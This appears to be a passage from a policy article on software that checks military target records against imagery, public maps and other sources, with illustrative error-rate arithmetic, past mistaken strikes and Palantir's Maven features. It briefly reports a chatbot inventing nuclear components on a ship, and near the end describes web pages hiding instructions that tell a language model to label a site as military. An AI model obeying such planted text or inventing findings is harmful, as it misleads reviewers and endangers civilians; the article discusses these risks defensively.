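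The idea predates today's language models. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2021), a report from the American research organisation CNA, argued that debates about military AI had dealt mainly with the duty not to attack civilians, and much less with the duty to take all feasible precautions to protect them. An automated check is one such precaution. According to *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict said that AI could help armed forces improve their record on civilian casualties, though she thought humans should remain accountable.

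### What the checker does

In the invented example of the communications centre, the army left the office block in 2021 and a clinic moved in, but the target record still dates from 2014 and relies on one informant.

The program first checks where the record came from and how old it is. It lists the original observations behind the record and leaves out later copies and summaries, so in this case only the informant's report remains. To date the record, it looks for when someone last observed the building, not when the record was last reviewed.

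Next, the program compares a recent satellite image of every target with one from about the time of the record, without waiting for a person to notice something odd. This kind of software detects change well but can't explain it. When Reuters used satellite data to map the damage in Minab, the analysis also picked out the town cemetery, where people had dug rows of graves for the children. A person or an image model has to work out what each change means, preferably without seeing the target's label.

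The program then searches public maps, business listings, school and hospital lists, and deconfliction notifications by distance from the site's coordinates rather than by the words in an officer's question. A search for everything within 100 metres of the building would find the remark about ambulances that the assistant in the previous section missed, if the program has access to it. A radius that is too small will miss a clinic whose map pin is slightly off, while one that is too large will match nearly every target in a city to a school.

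Finally, the program tests whether the coordinates match the written description. It splits the description into claims it can check at that location, such as the number of storeys or the street address. It has to look up the address in a different source from the one that supplied the coordinates, or the check will be circular.

For the clinic, the results might look like this (all details are invented):

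| Check | Target record | Other source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and provenance | One informant, 2014 | None | No observation for 12 years |
| Imagery | Antenna on the roof | January 2026 image with ambulances and no antenna | Contradiction |
| Maps and lists | Army communications centre | Clinic on a 2025 health ministry list, 20 metres away | Contradiction |
| Description | Five-storey office block | Five-storey building at the coordinates | Agreement, but a clinic would fit too |

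If nothing contradicts the record, the program names any independent source that supports it. If it finds none, it reports this and lists where it searched. Two sources are independent if one mistake could not have made both wrong. Software can test this only partly, by checking whether both come from the same observation. It should not count a source of unknown origin as independent.

A language model can also invent a finding. Torpey describes a separate episode in which a special operations analyst used a chatbot that falsely reported nuclear weapon components on a Chinese-flagged ship bound for Iran. To guard against this, ordinary software should attach the source image or page to each of the checker's findings and reject any quotation that is not in the original.

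### Finding contradictions in a large collection

Comparing two passages is fairly easy once someone has put them side by side. The harder task is to know which two to compare. A collection of n passages contains

n(n − 1)/2

pairs, so a million passages make about 500 billion pairs. At 1,000 comparisons a second, checking them all would take almost 16 years. A checker therefore has to search for likely conflicts first and compare only those.

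*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to find contradictions across a whole collection of documents. Earlier researchers had mostly looked for them between two sentences or within one document. Semnani and colleagues built CLAIRE, a system that searches Wikipedia for conflicting statements and shows possible conflicts to readers through a browser extension. The paper also introduces WikiCollide, a dataset of real contradictions from the English Wikipedia that other researchers can use to test their own systems.

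Developers often test whether a model has invented something by checking its output against Wikipedia, which they treat as correct. Semnani and colleagues point out that this method fails where Wikipedia contradicts itself. A test of a military assistant would have the same weakness if it treated the target database as correct.

Contradictions are probably easier to find in Wikipedia than in a target database. Many Wikipedia articles repeat the same facts, so an error in one is likely to conflict with another. A target database may hold only one record of a building in a provincial town, with no other record to check it against.

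To catch an error, the program has to find the contradicting passage and then recognise the contradiction. Shah and colleagues' experiment with internet standards measured only the second step. GPT-5.5 caught 23 of 24 errors without the wrong register entry and nine with it. Suppose the program finds the contradicting passage 70 percent of the time. It would then catch 67 percent of the errors without the wrong entry and 26 percent with it.

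The official target record could mislead a checker in the same way. Developers could warn the model that the record may be wrong, and could also have it describe the site from the other sources before it sees the record.

### How many errors a checker would catch

Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and the checker catches 90 percent of the errors but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the valid targets. These numbers are illustrative, and the catch rate is optimistic. The checker flags nine of the wrong targets and misses one. It also flags about 49 valid targets, which brings the total to about 58.

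Only about 15 percent of the flags are right, but checking just the flagged targets would still save work. If a person needs two hours to check a target properly, the 58 flagged targets would take about 117 hours, compared with 2,000 for the whole list.

The calculation assumes that the other sources are right when the target record is wrong. If a common-cause error affects every source the checker can search, the checker will find no contradiction. If four of the ten errors are of this kind, the checker catches 90 percent of the other six, or about five, and misses nearly five of the ten.

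A second checker would help little if it used the same sources. If W is the number of wrong targets, s the share of errors common to every source, c the catch rate and k the number of checkers, the expected number caught is

W × (1 − s) × (1 − (1 − c)^k).

The result can't exceed W × (1 − s), which is six in this example, however large k is. The table assumes that two checkers make their mistakes independently, and it leaves out the small chance that a false alarm coincides with a shared error.

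| Situation | Errors caught | Errors missed | Valid targets flagged | Chance that an unflagged target is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker, no shared errors | 9 | 1 | 49 or 50 | 1 in 940 |
| Two checkers, no shared errors | 9.9 | 0.1 | 97 | 1 in 8,900 |
| One checker, four shared errors | 5.4 | 4.6 | 49 or 50 | 1 in 205 |
| Two checkers, four shared errors | 5.9 | 4.1 | 97 | 1 in 220 |

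When errors are shared, the second checker nearly doubles the false alarms and finds, on average, about half an error more. A command would do better to spend the money on a source that doesn't share the mistake, such as a new photograph or someone who has lived in the town.

The value of a flag also depends on how common errors are. If 34 of the 1,000 targets are wrong, as in the earlier example of ageing records, about 39 percent of the flags are correct. If only one target is wrong, fewer than 2 percent of the flags are correct. Officers who have dismissed 50 false alarms in a row may dismiss the next flag without reading it.

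A command can set the checker to flag only stronger contradictions. Suppose this lowers the catch rate to 70 percent and the false alarm rate to 1 percent. If the sources share no errors, the checker flags about 17 targets and misses three errors. Reviewing the flagged targets takes about 34 hours, which is 83 hours less than with the more sensitive setting, but two more errors get through. For fixed buildings, finding each additional wrong target is worth the extra 42 hours of staff time.

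*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a September 2026 hearing in Washington where critics raised this concern. A checker would narrow the gap between the software's speed and the reviewers'. But to approve 1,000 targets in a day, a command would still need about 12 people working ten hours each to examine the 58 flags.

### The checker and five past strikes

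In each of the strikes below, someone had information that contradicted the planners and did not come from the same mistake.

| Strike | Independent source at the time | What a checker could have reported |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, 1999 | Phone book, diplomatic list and US officials who had visited the embassy | The databases have the embassy at an old address |
| Kandahar, 2001 | The battalion commander's sighting of a cave at least 2.5 km south of the hill | The coordinates are on the hill, not at the cave |
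| Takhar, 2010 | Local officials and election coverage on television | The supposed alias is the name of a real man in public life |
| Kunduz, 2015 | The hospital's correct coordinates in the no-strike database | The new aim point is a hospital |
| Minab, 2026 | School website, business listing, Google Maps and imagery from 2018 onwards | The building is a school |

Detecting the errors at Kunduz and Kandahar would have required the simplest software. A program only had to measure the distance from the aim point to a hospital in Kunduz, or to the cave in Kandahar. But both errors arose shortly before the attack, so a check of the target folder the week before would have missed them. The program would have had to run again on the coordinates that the crew was about to use. In Kandahar, it would also have needed the description of the cave in a form that software could read.

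It is less certain that an automated check would have caught the error behind the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Tenet told Congress that officials later found some maps that showed the embassy in the right place and others that did not, including some that the Yugoslav government had produced after 1996. A check might have shown that the maps disagreed, but not which was right. That should have been enough for someone to ask an American who had visited the embassy. In 1999, though, much of the evidence was on paper or in people's memories, so no program could have searched it.

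Minab had the most public evidence, but some of it could be misread. The school's published address included the name of the missile unit next door. A model might take that name as support for the military label and miss that the address was for a school behind the unit. The school had been online for years, so a command could have found it well before the war. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine officer at CSIS, told Reuters that the military should review its target lists periodically and more closely. Software could run such reviews every month.

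The Takhar strike would have required a checker that compares people instead of places. The checker would also have had to overcome the analysts' main assumption, that the name Zabet Amanullah was an alias for their target. Because of that assumption, they might have seen a report that a man of that name was campaigning openly as good cover. The real Amanullah's passport would have been more useful, because it showed that he was in India when the target was supposed to be in Afghanistan. The analysts did not have the passport, but they could have asked him or his colleagues about his travels.

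Five famous disasters are a poor sample for testing a checker. They became famous partly because investigators later found the contrary evidence, and other mistaken strikes may have had none. The list also contains no valid targets, so testers cannot use it to measure the false-alarm rate. CNA's analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm from 20 years of military operations may offer better test cases. It sorted the causes into 12 pathways and found at least one in every incident. Testers could draw misidentifications at random from a collection like this, mix them with valid targets, and give the checker only the information available before each strike.

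CNA also warned that no solution would eliminate civilian harm. An automated check can't prevent civilian harm when the information is correct, as when a passenger train reached a bridge that NATO was attacking during the Kosovo campaign.

### What Palantir added to Maven

After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that resemble parts of this checker. Torpey reports that a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg the functions "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target". They also flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, and have reportedly caught some anomalies.

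That is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how well the functions work. Finding some anomalies could mean finding ten serious errors in 20 flags, or ten misspelled names in 5,000. It is also unclear whether the functions search outside the military's own files. If they only check the "underlying intelligence", they could find an old date or two conflicting reports, but not a school website that nobody has added to the system.

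In November 2026, a week after the Democrats won the midterm elections, Palantir sent US officials and military experts a white paper on reducing civilian harm. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) revealed the paper, in which Palantir promises that its software can "proactively" identify and mitigate harm to civilians. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *TIME Reports GTA VI Launch, Palantir's Pentagon Pitch and Schumer's Leadership Fight* (2026), the features seem to address flaws that contributed to the Minab strike. Experts on international law and armed conflict criticised the pitch. TIME also found the claims hard to assess because the software has no independent oversight.

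Palantir has a commercial reason to make this offer now. TIME connected the offer to the company's position in a divided Washington, and more than 120 House Democrats had asked the Pentagon in March about Maven's role at Minab. The functions may still be useful, but Palantir's motive makes its own description weak evidence of how well they work. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published test results.

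The new functions also complicate Palantir's defence that it was not responsible for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence. That defence was already incomplete, because Maven did more than display the government's data. Its output included the Minab site as a recommended target for the first day. Now that Palantir offers software to find such deficiencies, officers have good reason to rely on it. The contract should therefore specify which errors the software looks for and who is responsible if it misses one.

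Palantir's Shyam Sankar describes targeting as a process, according to Stan, and the new check's usefulness depends largely on when it runs in that process. A contradiction is easier to investigate before a target joins the list than after a commander has approved the strike, when the schedule leaves less time to resolve doubts, as the CIA officer who had doubts about the Belgrade target discovered.

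General claims that Maven protects civilians deserve scepticism. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven's AI targeting had reduced harm or made strikes more accurate. A rise in deaths does not by itself prove that AI made targeting worse, since the number of strikes and the places under attack may also have changed. A fair comparison would use the rate of mistaken strikes on similar targets. But those who say the system saves lives should have to prove it, and they have the data to do so if it is true.

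Practice folders with known errors could test the new functions, as well as a red team, without revealing real targets. An independent team could run Maven with and without the functions and publish the share of errors caught and the false-alarm rate. It should report results separately for stale records, wrong coordinates and mistaken identities, because a high average could hide a failure on one of them.

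### How a checker can fail

An enemy could add false schools to a public map to protect its barracks. Suppose a target has a 1 percent chance of being a school before anyone checks the map, and 80 percent of schools appear on the map (all the numbers in this section are illustrative). If only 0.5 percent of military buildings are labeled as schools by mistake, finding a school label on the target raises the chance that it is a school to 62 percent. If the enemy has put false labels on 20 percent of its military buildings, the label raises the chance to only 4 percent.

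False labels make the map less informative, but even a 4 percent chance of hitting a school justifies looking at a recent photograph. The age of the evidence also helps identify fakes, because a label added last week is much easier to fake than years of archived web pages and murals in old satellite images. An enemy could still exhaust the reviewers by adding many false school labels, so the checker should rank flags by how hard the evidence would be to fake.

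Searching the internet also has risks. If an agent visits a school's website the day before a strike, someone watching the site's traffic might guess the target. The military can avoid this by downloading whole maps and directories in advance, but those copies go out of date like any other record. A web page can also contain hidden instructions meant for language models, such as an order to report the site as military. The model that reads web pages should not be able to change a target record or approve a result.

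A check that finds nothing can give false confidence. Some Central Command staff already expected Maven to catch outdated records before it had any such function, and they would have more reason to expect it now. Finding nothing is weaker evidence in places where fewer schools appear online. If a target has a 1 percent chance of being a school, a search that finds nothing lowers that chance to about 0.4 percent in a town where 60 percent of schools appear online, but only to about 0.9 percent in a rural district where 10 percent do.

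The wording of the result can reduce this problem. "No independent source found" encourages reviewers to keep checking, while a green tick suggests that the target is safe to attack. The program should also distinguish a search that found nothing from one that failed, for example because clouds covered the site or the directory was in a language the program handles badly. A command could occasionally add known errors to the live list to test whether reviewers still examine targets that the software has passed. It would need safeguards to keep those errors from reaching a weapon.

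Commanders can also override a correct warning, as they reportedly did with the notices about old intelligence before Minab. One remedy is to hold every flagged target until a named officer has examined the evidence and recorded a reason for going ahead. In the main example, this would delay about 49 valid targets in 1,000, which is tolerable for buildings but may not be for missile launchers. Troops under fire would need an exception that allows faster approval.

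Recording a reason for overriding a warning would make the decision to strike harder to excuse, though it would not stop a commander who is determined to attack. A commander who reads that a building has had playground markings since 2018 and strikes it anyway can hardly claim to have been unaware of the risk. This gives commanders a reason to take warnings seriously but also to want fewer of them, so an office outside the command should set the checker's sensitivity.
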